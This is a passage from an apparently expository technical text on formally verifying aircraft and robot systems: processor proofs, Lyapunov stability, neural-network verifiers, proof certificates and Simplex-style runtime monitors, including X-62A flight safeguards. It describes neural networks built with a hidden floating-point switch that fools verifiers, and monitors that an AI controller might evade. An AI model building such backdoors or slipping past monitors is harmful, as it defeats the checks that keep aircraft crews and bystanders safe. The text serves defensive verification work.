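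Cohn argued in 1989 that a proof can only relate one description to another, because we cannot reason in logic about a physical chip or a designer's intention. A person has to judge whether the higher-level description captures what the designers wanted and whether the lower-level one matches the silicon. She also objected to publicity that presented VIPER as having a proven design, because people who took this to mean the chip could not fail might use it where failure would be disastrous.

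The publicity led to a lawsuit in 1991, when Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER technology, sued the Ministry of Defence, alleging that the ministry had misrepresented how much had been proved. The ministry contested the claim, and Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so no court decided what a seller may call "proved". A review for NASA in the same period concluded that the verification had never been completed. Further work could have supplied the missing proofs that Charter complained about, but Cohn's point would have applied even if every proof had been finished.

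### Processors verified in HOL4

Later work in HOL4 has gone further than VIPER did. Fox's ARM6 proof covered a commercial design, though at the level of its internal organisation, not its gates. Nemati and colleagues point out that such proofs require access to the hardware design, which manufacturers of modern processors rarely give outsiders.

Researchers can avoid this problem by designing their own processor. In 2019 Andreas Lööw, Myreen and others presented Silver, a small processor with a correctness proof in HOL4, and extended the CakeML compiler to produce code for it. For small programs such as a word counter, they could prove a single theorem linking the program's specification to the processor's description in Verilog, a standard language for circuits. The compiler and processor proofs use the same instruction-set model in the same prover, so an error like the one in CBNZ would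 make one of them fail.

Silver ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. The manufacturer's software that turned the Verilog into a configuration was unverified. Lööw later built a verified compiler for part of that job, but the FPGA itself and the final placement of the circuits on it still had to be trusted. Silver is also far simpler than the processor in an aircraft's mission computer. It might suit a small component such as the payload's state machine, with the camera and planner on a separate commercial chip. The state machine would then share no caches with the camera and planner, but the aircraft would need extra wiring and carry more weight.

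### What stays physical

Even a verified processor is a physical object among others. Engineers have models for most of what can go wrong, but each model has a limit:

| Physical problem | What engineers can model | What the model leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that write directly to memory | A processor together with its devices | Whether the real device behaves like its model |
| Bit flips | How often they occur, and designs that survive a given number | More flips than the design allows for |
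| Manufacturing faults | Standard faults, such as a wire stuck at 0, which guide factory tests | Faults of other types, and wear in service |
| Tampering | Particular leaks, such as power consumption | An attacker who opens the case and alters the circuit |
| Radio links | Lost, delayed and altered messages | Whether any message gets through jamming |
| Sensors | A maximum error | A sensor that breaks or that an enemy deceives |

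Direct memory access is the easiest of these to handle because its rules resemble those for page tables. Nemati and his colleagues explain that, to support it, the PROSPER hypervisor would have to control a device's settings, let the device write only to data blocks, and include the device's access in its counts. Other researchers had already added devices to the ARM model and proved that the extended model has the two basic processor properties on which PROSPER's isolation depends.

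Bit flips are harder to deal with because they break the rules of the instruction set. Cosmic rays cause some, and attackers can cause others with Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly reading their neighbours. One flipped bit in a page table could change a page from read-only to writable even if every program ran correctly. Error-correcting memory repairs single flips, and an engineer can prove that the correcting circuit works, but the guarantee for the aircraft then becomes probabilistic.

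Sensor errors are the easiest to include in a theorem about flight. For example, an engineer can assume that the measured altitude is within five metres of the true altitude and use this to prove that the aircraft stays above a safe height. Other instruments can check that assumption during the flight.

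## Proofs about control laws and neural networks

To use an assumption such as "the measured altitude is within five metres of the true altitude", an engineer has to prove something about the controller that acts on the measurement. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the standard method in 1892. The engineer finds a quantity, somewhat like energy, that is zero when the aircraft is where it should be and positive otherwise, then proves that the controller always makes it shrink.

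### An altitude controller

Let e be the aircraft's height above its target altitude, in metres. Suppose the controller orders a climb rate of −0.5e metres per second and the aircraft obeys at once. If it is 10 metres too high, it descends at 5 metres per second and slows down as it gets closer. Take V = e². Its rate of change is

dV/dt = 2e × (−0.5e) = −e²,

which is negative unless e is zero. V therefore keeps shrinking, whatever the starting altitude. In this case we can also solve the equation, and the error falls from 10 metres to half a metre in six seconds. For most aircraft nobody can solve the equations exactly, but Lyapunov's argument doesn't need the solution.

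Now add a vertical wind of up to 2 metres per second. In the worst case,

dV/dt = −e² + 4|e|,

which is negative only when the error exceeds 4 metres. If the altimeter can also be wrong by 5 metres, the limit rises to 9 metres. The theorem then guarantees that the aircraft settles within about nine metres of its target, so a safe target has to be at least that far above the tallest obstacle.

This proof treats time as continuous, whereas a real controller updates its commands at intervals. With an update every 0.1 seconds, each update leaves 95% of the error, so the error shrinks towards zero. But if an overloaded processor updates only every 5 seconds, an aircraft that starts 10 metres too high will be 15 metres too low after the first update and 22.5 metres too high after the second. The proof also assumes exact real numbers, but this matters much less here. 32-bit floating-point numbers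 near 10,000 are about a millimetre apart, so rounding has the same effect as a very small altimeter error.

### Attitude control in Isabelle and HOL Light

Jasim and Veres (2023), in *Verification framework for control theory of aircraft*, apply Lyapunov's method to the attitude of a multirotor drone, meaning the direction in which it points and tilts. Their proof is in Isabelle/HOL. The error now consists of six numbers (three for the angles and three for how fast they change), and V is a weighted sum of their squares and products. The controller computes the torque that would produce the desired rotation, then adds a correction large enough to overcome the worst disturbance. The proof assumes that

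- the rotation that the autopilot asks for never accelerates beyond a known limit;
- the disturbing torque, for example from wind, stays below a known constant;
- the drone's inertia lies within known limits, and the controller's estimate of it is close enough.

From these assumptions they conclude that V always shrinks and that the error converges to zero. This conclusion seems too strong. To avoid abrupt switching, their correction fades to zero as the error does, so a steady torque from the wind would push the drone away again, just as a steady wind of 2 metres per second holds the altitude controller 4 metres off its target. The Isabelle theorem presumably relies on a further assumption that excludes this case, and an auditor should find out what it is.

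*Formal Methods for the Design and Verification of UAV Feedback Controls* (Jasim, 2021) divides the verification of a controller into three stages: a precise specification, a proof that the design meets it, and a proof about the code. The Isabelle proof belongs to the second stage and does not cover programming errors, rounding, or faults in sensors and motors. It needs higher-order logic because a gust is a function of time, so a claim about every gust must quantify over all functions of a certain kind.

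The second tool in the framework is MetiTarski, an automated prover for inequalities between real numbers. Jasim and Veres propose running it on the autopilot's computer during flight. MetiTarski would use the autopilot's current measurements to check whether V is shrinking, and the autopilot would warn the pilot if it was not. They tested this in simulation, with a strong, continuous gust that the controller could not overcome, but have not reported a flight.

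*Formal Analysis of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Higher-order-logic Theorem Proving* (Abed, Rashid and Hasan, 2020) uses HOL Light, a closer relative of HOL4. The paper formalises matrices of complex numbers, the conversion between ground-relative and aircraft-relative directions, and systems with several inputs and outputs. It uses these to prove the stability of a small aircraft named CropCam. The paper's model also consists of differential equations in continuous time, with exact arithmetic.

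### Failure probabilities in HOL4

The altitude proof no longer applies once the altimeter breaks. Engineers can use HOL4's theory of probability to prove how likely such failures are. *Formal Dependability Modeling and Analysis* (2016) lists applications of this theory to circuits, memory chips and reliability diagrams. In *Towards Formal Fault Tree Analysis using Theorem Proving* (2015), Ahmed and Hasan added fault trees, which describe how failures of parts combine to make the whole system fail, and applied them to a satellite's solar array. In *Formal FT-based Cause-Consequence Reliability Analysis using Theorem Proving* (2021), Abdelghany and Tahar combined fault trees with diagrams of what happens after a failure to analyse a model power network.

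The basic theorems concern two kinds of gate. An AND gate represents a failure that needs all of the events F₁ to Fₙ, and an OR gate one that needs at least one of them:

P(AND) = P(F₁) × … × P(Fₙ)

P(OR) = 1 − (1 − P(F₁)) × … × (1 − P(Fₙ)).

Both theorems assume that the events are independent. Suppose an aircraft has two radios, each of which fails on one flight in a thousand. By the AND theorem, both fail on one flight in a million. But if the radios share a power supply that fails on one flight in ten thousand, the true figure is about a hundred times higher. HOL4 would accept the calculation for either design, because independence is an assumption in the theorem. The engineer has to notice the shared power supply and add it to the tree as a separate event.

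### What a verifier proves about a neural network

A learned controller replaces a formula like −0.5e with a neural network, in which training has set thousands or millions of numbers. Nobody can prove much about such a network by reading it, so researchers have built automatic verifiers. The properties they handle usually have the form

for every input x in region X, the output N(x) is in region Y.

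Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, give a toy network that is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and two neurons. Each neuron applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

v₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)

v₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = 2v₂ − v₁.

The simplest method tracks the lowest and highest possible value at each step. The sum 2x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 3, and so does v₁. The difference x₂ − x₁ lies between −1 and 1, so v₂ lies between 0 and 1. The output y is then at least 2 × 0 − 3 = −3 and at most 2 × 1 − 0 = 2. Desmartin and colleagues ask whether y can reach 4, and these bounds prove that it cannot.

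The true maximum is 1, however. The bound of 2 would require v₂ to be 1 while v₁ is 0, and that is impossible, because v₂ is 1 only when x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0, which makes v₁ equal to 1 as well. In a network with many layers, this kind of slack builds up until the bounds are useless. Better verifiers therefore keep track of how the neurons depend on the inputs. When z lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line 0.5z + 0.5. So 2v₂ is at most x₂ − x₁ + 1, and

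y ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1) − (2x₁ + x₂) = 1 − 3x₁ ≤ 1.

If straight lines aren't enough, the verifier splits the problem into a case where a neuron is on and a case where it is off. Each case is easier, but the number of cases can double with every neuron it splits.

### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

The historical test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the positions and motion of the two aircraft, and one output for each of five advisories. The ten properties to be verified are easy to state, such as one about the advice given when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The original verification in 2017 took between seconds and days per query, and some queries never finished.

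Researchers now compare verifiers at an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 sets, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Tools had about two minutes for each ACAS Xu query, and the leading ones needed only a few seconds for many of them. The results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, on some of the other problems show what is feasible:

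| Network | Parameters | Property | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to some or all of 150,528 pixel values | Proved 18 of 18 |
| Controller for a simulated quadrotor | 275 | A Lyapunov condition holds in a given region | Proved 68 and refuted 12 of 80 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives tiny changes to every pixel | Proved 123 of 200 |
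| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The label survives small changes to every pixel | Proved none and refuted 36 of 45 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The number of neurons that can switch on or off within the input region matters more, as does how well straight lines approximate the network's other operations. The quadrotor result combines both subjects of this section, since it proves Lyapunov's condition for a neural network controller. But its designers also replaced the equations of flight with a small network that approximates them, so the proof is about that approximation.

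### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a large program, usually written for speed, and it can be wrong. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, yet the fourth-placed tool still had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, although Claude Code wrote it over two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University.

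These counts can miss errors, because a tool that wrongly reports that a property holds loses points only when another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers in the table, a tool named ACT reported that all 200 properties held, far more than any other tool, and lost no points. ACT may have found a better method, but a faulty tool that always answered "holds" would probably also have received full marks, because the test's designers had already removed nearly every query for which they could find a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the designers' warning that the test may not expose unsound verifiers.

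For an aircraft, the dangerous error is a verifier reporting that a property holds when it does not. One remedy is to prove the verifier itself correct. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, have done this for the part of a verifier that divides the input region into smaller pieces. Desmartin and colleagues consider it nearly infeasible for a whole mature verifier such as Marabou, and they check its answers instead.

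### Answers that a small program can check

If a property fails, the verifier can return an input that violates it. It is less obvious what evidence can show that no such input exists. For this, Marabou uses the Farkas lemma, a classical result about linear equations and inequalities. If a system of them has no solution, there is a list of multipliers that combines them into an obvious contradiction.

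Suppose we want to show that the toy network's output never reaches 1.5. Write z₂ for x₂ − x₁, the second neuron's value before ReLU. The first neuron's sum is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing, and the network satisfies

2x₁ + x₂ − v₁ = 0

x₂ − x₁ − z₂ = 0

2v₂ − v₁ − y = 0.

When the second neuron is on, v₂ = z₂. When it is off, v₂ = 0. The evidence consists of this split and three multipliers for each case:

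| Second neuron | Multipliers | Sum of the three equations | Largest value of the left side if y ≥ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | −1, 2, 1 | x₂ − 4x₁ − y = 0 | 1 − 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| Off | 0, 0, 1 | −v₁ − y = 0 | 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 |

In both cases the left side would have to be zero but is always negative, so y cannot reach 1.5. Finding the multipliers may take a lot of searching, but checking them takes only multiplication, addition and a comparison.

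Marabou already had a checker for such evidence, but it was written in C++ with floating-point numbers, so it was unclear whether the checker itself could be trusted. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker that uses exact fractions in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a prover. They used Imandra to prove that the multipliers rule out a solution, that the on and off cases cover every possibility, and that the eight rules Marabou uses to tighten bounds are sound. They have not yet combined these results into one theorem about the whole checker.

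On 90 queries about a network that steers a small robot, the C++ checker took about 0.05 seconds on average and the Imandra checker about 106 seconds. Its developers attribute much of the difference to data structures they chose to make the proofs easier. The evidence to be checked can also be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a method that removes unused steps and shrinks the evidence by 37% to 82% on average. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) states that a contradiction among linear constraints on d variables can always be shown with at most d + 1 of them.

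The competition does not yet require such evidence for "holds" answers, though its organisers call this a long-term goal. Requiring it would already be a good rule for aircraft, especially now that an AI agent can write a fast verifier in two months, perhaps without anyone having read all of its code.

### A certifier proved in Dafny

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes a program that checks, without searching through the network, whether a small change to the input could have changed a classifier's answer. Once for each network, the program computes a limit L on how fast the gap between two output scores can change as the input changes. No change of size ε can alter the answer if the winning score leads every other score by more than ε × L. For example, if the scores are 7.0 and 5.5, L is 4 and ε is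 0.3, the lead of 1.5 exceeds ε × L, which is 1.2, so the program certifies the answer. Certification takes about 8 milliseconds per answer.

The idea comes from an earlier certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues, whose code had no proof. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to fool it:

- They repeatedly halved the numbers in one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, and doubled those in the next. The network's answers stayed the same, but the old certifier computed a limit L that was far too small. It certified nearly all of the 10,000 test images against large changes, and Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks on 8,682 of those.
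- If all the scores were equal, the old certifier accepted the answer for any ε, although the slightest change could alter it.
- For a network with extremely small numbers, rounding turned L into exactly zero, which made every answer look safe.

The new program, written and verified in Dafny, rules out all three. It certified 95.74% of the digit images at ε = 0.3, only 0.02 percentage points fewer than the old program. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it certified 46%, and computing the limits took 19 hours. The network for those photographs was right only 57.7% of the time, because the method so far works only for a simple type of network. A certified answer can also be wrong, since the theorem guarantees only that a small change to the image would not alter the answer. Dafny's verifier has no correctness proof.

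### Proofs over real numbers, networks in floating point

Tobler and colleagues use exact fractions in their certifier, but they model the network as if it computed with real numbers. The network on the aircraft uses floating-point numbers, for which the order of operations matters. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add numbers in whatever order is fastest, and that order may differ from one run to the next.

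In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding errors to find inputs that broke properties two verifiers had accepted. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with a hidden switch, in which a few neurons compute a sum like the one above, whose result depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic. The switch stays off in exact arithmetic, but on a chosen type of computer it turns on and changes the network's answers. Every verifier they tested wrongly accepted such networks.

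Running the verifier with exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would then apply to a network without rounding, and the aircraft runs one with rounding. In the altitude controller, rounding had the same effect as a millimetre of altimeter error, but in a network built to exploit rounding, it can reverse every decision. An air force that buys a network from a supplier therefore has more reason to worry than one that trains its own, though even a network built without that intent can produce a different answer on the aircraft when two scores are nearly equal.

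The defence is to prove the property for the arithmetic the aircraft will use, with a fixed order of operations. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, as promising because their rounding errors have a known limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the gap Tobler and colleagues left.

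### How little of this is in HOL4

Very little of this work on neural networks uses HOL4. The checkers described above are in Imandra and Dafny. *TorchLean* (2026) defines networks in Lean and proves bounds about the same definition that it executes, which removes one possible mismatch between the network verified and the network run. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how to use a network verifier's result in a proof about a whole system, in any of several provers. The prover currently has to trust that result, and checking the verifier's evidence inside the prover is future work. In HOL4, such a result would carry an oracle tag.

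Most of the parts needed for a better approach already exist. A checker for Farkas multipliers is a short program that works on fractions. An engineer could define it as a HOL4 function, prove it sound, and use CakeML to compile it to machine code with a proof that the code matches the function. HOL4 also has the verified checker for rounding errors mentioned in the section on compiled code, which could help with the floating-point gap. The result would be a theorem about a network in the same prover as the policy for Alice and Bob, so connecting the two would require no translation between provers.

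### No formula for "pedestrian"

All of these methods need someone to write down the regions X and Y. This is easy for ACAS Xu, because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. But a camera image is a list of pixel values, and nobody knows a formula that is true of exactly the lists that show a pedestrian or a hostile vehicle. Such a formula could detect these objects itself, so we would hardly need the network. Desmartin and colleagues count missing specifications among the field's major challenges.

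Researchers have found two main substitutes. The first is to prove that a network's label for a particular image stays the same under small changes. These changes can be very small. In one set of competition problems, a camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree, and the best tools proved 93 of the 100 properties. An aircraft flying at 20 metres per second covers a hundredth of a millimetre in half a microsecond. Such a theorem also does not show that the original label is correct, so it can hold for a network that labels a bus as a tank.

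The second substitute for the camera is a model with only a few inputs. For an aircraft that taxis along a runway line, researchers trained a second network to generate camera images from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading, and two numbers that stand for everything else, such as the light. They then joined this network to the controller and verified the pair. The property is now about position and heading, which engineers care about. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover puddles on the runway if the generator never learned to draw them.

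The best reply to this problem, in my view of the field's options the most practical one too, is a contract on perception error.

With this approach, an engineer specifies how wrong the detector may be about the world instead of describing pedestrians in pixels. For the altimeter, the contract was "within five metres". For a camera, it might be "if a person is within 50 metres of the aim point, the detector reports them in at least one of any ten consecutive frames". The engineer could take this contract as an assumption in HOL4 and prove that Bob always gets a warning before a release. Testers can check the assumption by flying over people in a field.

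The proof then depends on how well the tests support the contract. If a detector misses nobody in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a miss rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss, under conditions like those of the mission. Such trials are expensive but possible for people who are not trying to hide. They provide much weaker support against an enemy, who will look for camouflage or a patterned patch that the trials left out.

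A second reply is that armies and airlines rely on human observers, who have no formula for "pedestrian" either. This is fair, and it suggests that a proof about the rest of the aircraft is worth having even when perception has only been tested. But people have much more experience of how human observers fail than of how networks fail.

Designers can also avoid the question in some cases. Friendly vehicles can carry machine-readable tags, as they did in the Carnegie Mellon wargame, and designers can use HOL4 to reason about authenticated tags. Other sensors can detect some contract breaches in flight, early enough for a monitor to switch to a simpler controller. Neither method helps much with an untagged pedestrian whom every sensor misses. Bob's release order would then pass every check in the access-control proof, even though he based it on a network's incorrect classification of the road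 as empty.

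## Proved monitors around unproved controllers

Engineers who cannot prove that a controller, such as a neural network, always gives good commands can still check each command before the vehicle acts on it. This approach is called runtime assurance, and its standard design, the Simplex architecture, dates from the 1990s. The unproved controller proposes a command, and a small, proved monitor checks whether the command is safe in the current situation. If it isn't, a simple fallback such as braking takes over until the danger has passed. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan et al., 2019) describes the controller's decision as "an untrusted suggestion".

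The proof needs to cover only the monitor and the fallback, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof. The idea also works for controllers that don't learn. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a second one, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the 747's limits.

*Certified Control* distinguishes the safe region, where no collision has occurred, from a smaller recovery region, the states from which the fallback can always keep the vehicle safe. The monitor has to keep the vehicle in the recovery region, because a car heading for a wall at motorway speed is still in the safe region when it is one metre away, but can no longer brake in time. Most of the mathematics goes into working out where the recovery region ends.

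### How much room a robot needs

Suppose a robot is driving at v metres per second straight towards a wall d metres away. It can brake at B and accelerate at up to A (both in metres per second squared), and its monitor runs once every T seconds.

A monitor that allows acceleration whenever the wall is farther away than the robot's stopping distance, v²/2B, is unsafe because the robot can keep accelerating until the next check. Suppose the robot is 3 metres from the wall and moving at v = 4 metres per second, with braking B = 4 and acceleration A = 2 metres per second squared, and the next check is T = 0.5 seconds away. Its stopping distance is 2 metres, so the monitor lets it accelerate. By the next check, it has travelled 2.25 metres and reached 5 metres per second. It now needs 3.125 metres to stop but has only 0.75, so even if it brakes fully, it hits the wall at about 4.4 metres per second.

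The check has to allow for the distance covered during the period and for the higher speed at the end of it:

d ≥ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

With the same numbers, this is 2 + 0.25 + 3.125 = 5.375 metres.

To prove that this check is enough for a drive of any length, we need an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the drive. Here the invariant is d ≥ v²/2B, which means the robot can still stop in time. If the check passes, the invariant holds at the end of the period, and at every moment before it, because a shorter burst of acceleration needs less room. If the check fails, the robot brakes, and each metre it travels while braking takes a metre off its stopping distance. The invariant therefore holds in both cases, so d never falls below zero.

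If the robot only holds its speed, the monitor can use 0 in place of A, and the required distance is 4 metres. Between 4 and 5.375 metres from the wall, the robot may therefore keep going but not speed up. If the monitor ran only once a second, the robot would need to be at least 9.5 metres from the wall to accelerate.

A robot needs more clearance when the obstacle is also moving. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers another 2.625 metres in the 1.75 seconds the robot could take to stop, which brings the total to 8 metres. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) prove several collision-avoidance properties in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. "Passive safety" means that the robot never hits anything while it is moving, though something may still run into it once it has stopped. As they point out, this allows a robot to stop right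 in front of a vehicle that has no time to react. Their "passive friendly safety" also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it, which depends on an assumption about how well they can brake.

### VeriPhy

VeriPhy, a set of tools that Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built, automates most of the work of getting from a proof on paper about distances to a program that runs on a robot. Their example is a slow robot that can change speed almost instantly, so the safe distance is just TV, where V is its top speed.

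1. **Prove the model safe.** The engineer describes the robot as a loop of decisions and motion. If d ≥ TV, the controller may choose any speed from 0 to V, and it may always choose to stop. The distance then shrinks at the chosen speed for at most T seconds. The prover KeYmaera X, which is built for systems that mix discrete decisions with differential equations, checks that d never becomes negative. Because the model leaves the choice of speed open, one proof covers every controller that keeps to the rule.
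2. **Derive the monitor.** A tool called ModelPlex turns the model into two tests on actual numbers. A new speed u passes the control test if u = 0, or if d ≥ TV and 0 ≤ u ≤ V. The physics test runs after each movement. It passes if the time t since the last decision is at most T and the remaining distance is at least v(T − t). If the obstacle has jumped forward, or the robot has moved faster than it should, this test fails.
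3. **Replace real numbers.** The proof uses exact real numbers, but the robot's processor uses 32-bit whole numbers. VeriPhy therefore stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. A comparison can come out true, false or unknown, and the monitor treats "unknown" as a failure. A proof in Isabelle/HOL shows that whatever these bounds establish is also true of the real quantities.
4. **Recheck the first proof.** KeYmaera X exports its proof, and a checker with its own correctness proof in Isabelle/HOL goes through it again. The developers translated the checker's definitions into HOL4 by hand and compiled it with CakeML. It checks the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.
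5. **Compile the monitor.** The monitor, too, is a CakeML program. A proof in HOL4 connects its machine code to the model.

The result is a theorem about the machine code: if the sensor readings are accurate, the physics test has never failed, and the program has not run out of memory, then the robot has not hit anything.

Bohrer and colleagues say they still have to trust an outside solver for facts about real arithmetic, the hand translation between Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, and the C functions that read the sensor and drive the motors. They also assume that the unproved controller cannot write to the monitor's memory, which a separation kernel such as seL4 could ensure. CakeML's garbage collector runs once every period, which keeps its pauses predictable.

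### What the robot did

The small wheeled test robot had a top speed of 25 centimetres per second and a laser distance sensor, and it started 75 centimetres from an obstacle. One controller behaved properly, and the other was designed to speed up close to the obstacle. The monitor detected the faulty controller, and the fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle and stopped the robot about 2.6 centimetres away. The robot also followed the obstacle when it moved away and stopped before reaching it when it came closer.

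In simulation, the team also broke the physical assumptions, with large sensor disturbances and an obstacle designed to cause a crash. The physics test detected both. When this happens, the program leaves its loop and runs whatever emergency code the user has written, and the theorem no longer applies. According to the paper's text, the fallback kept the simulated robot safe, but according to the caption of the graph of these runs, the environment caused a collision, so it is unclear how well the fallback worked.

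The 2019 study by Bohrer and colleagues gives a better idea of how often a monitor intervenes. They applied VeriPhy to a simulated car that followed waypoints through three courses, with a tolerance of one metre around the ideal path. The table shows results for the slowest and fastest versions of one conventional controller and for amateur human drivers.

| Course | Driver | Average speed (m/s) | Control test failed | Physics test failed |
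|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Slow controller | 6.3 | 0.1% | 8% |
| Rectangle | Fast controller | 12.6 | 0.2% | 14% |
| Rectangle | Human | 9.9 | 1.1% | 41% |
| Tight turns | Slow controller | 4.0 | 1.0% | 4% |
| Tight turns | Fast controller | 4.7 | 4.7% | 11% |
| Tight turns | Human | 9.7 | 3.6% | 21% |
| Wide, fast curves | Slow controller | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide, fast curves | Fast controller | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |
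| Wide, fast curves | Human | 28.9 | 0.3% | 48% |

The monitor rarely had to reject a decision. The physics test failed more often, because the simulator's car does not move exactly as the simple model predicts. On the fast curves, the car's motion fell outside the model two-thirds of the time. The car broke no safety rule in any run, but for much of the fastest course that was because braking happened to work, not because the theorem guaranteed it. With a more detailed model the test would fail less often, but the proof would be harder.

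### Checking a network before it flies

The same monitor formula can be useful before the vehicle moves at all. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, take a control rule with a proof in KeYmaera X and ask a network verifier whether

for every state x that satisfies the invariant, the network's choice N(x) passes the monitor.

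If the answer is yes, the safety theorem applies to the network itself, for drives or flights of any length, and the fallback never has to correct it. Most earlier methods that account for the vehicle's motion cover only a fixed period, often just seconds.

They tried this on networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Each possible previous piece of advice has its own network of 270 neurons. When the other aircraft was in level flight, two of the eight networks were proved safe, those used after "do not climb" and "do not descend". Each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six networks each had thousands of unsafe regions, up to 49,428. In one example, the network has told the pilot to climb and then tells the pilot to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later. Even the two safe networks had failures when the other aircraft was climbing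 or descending. A network they trained to steer an airship performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because an unlikely gust could make it fail.

These results strongly support keeping a monitor on board. A designer can still use one of the six unsafe networks if a monitor derived from the same proof checks its advice, and the list of unsafe regions shows where the monitor would have to intervene. *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, by Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, uses the same logic to guard networks that drive a ground vehicle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends Simplex for systems whose learned parts are too large to verify completely, with the aim of limiting what the network may do rather than proving it correct.

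### From taxiing to fighter jets

Taxiing is a natural first use for a learned controller on an aircraft, because the fallback can be to brake. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) simulates an aircraft that taxis under such a scheme. The monitor has to detect when the vision system has failed. Nobody has a formula for that, so the monitor learns from recorded failures, and its guarantee is therefore statistical, unlike VeriPhy's. To miss no more than one failure in a hundred, it needs at least 100 recorded failures. With fewer, it may have to raise the alarm all the time.

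AI agents have also flown a real jet, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified for experiments. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports 12 such flights in December 2022. Three kinds of safeguard protect an aircraft like this.

The first is a set of envelope trips. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the X-62A's system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft gets close to one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. This is Simplex with a person as the last part of the fallback. The X-62A's system has protected crews from experimental software since the late 1990s, long before that software included neural networks.

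Crews can also switch the agent off by hand. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) explains that test pilots fly on board so that they can do this. In tests that Aerospace America describes, the crew took off manually, chose an agent on a tablet and let it try to dodge a simulated missile. They took back control when the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit.

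The third guard changes the command instead of disconnecting whoever gave it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts the abrupt switch in Simplex with filters that step in gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested such a filter on the X-62A in September 2024. Their program, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn now, and computes h, the smallest margin to any limit during that turn. It then sends

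(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × turning command, with λ = e^(−βh),

where the constant β sets how early it steps in. Far from every limit, λ is close to zero and the pilot notices nothing. When the margin is gone, λ is 1 and the turn takes over completely.

The pilots flew 14 test scenarios and deliberately tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between the altitude limits of 18,700 and 22,700 feet and did not cross the geofence. For acceleration, Guardrails used a simple limiter that capped the pilot's command at 4 g. The aircraft overshot the capped command, so the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g. The flights tested Guardrails only against human commands, and an AI agent might find odd combinations of commands that no pilot would try.

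### Where the guarantee stops

Each monitor covers only the hazards someone specified. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most filters check whether the next movement could cause a collision, but not whether the vehicle can still reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget. The planner on Alice and Bob's aircraft could choose a route where every turn is safe but that leaves too little fuel to get home.

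The monitor also relies entirely on sensor readings. The laser on the VeriPhy robot detected about 94% of obstacles, but the theorem assumes that it detects all of them. A physics test may detect the error when a missed obstacle suddenly appears at close range, but by then the robot may be too close to stop.

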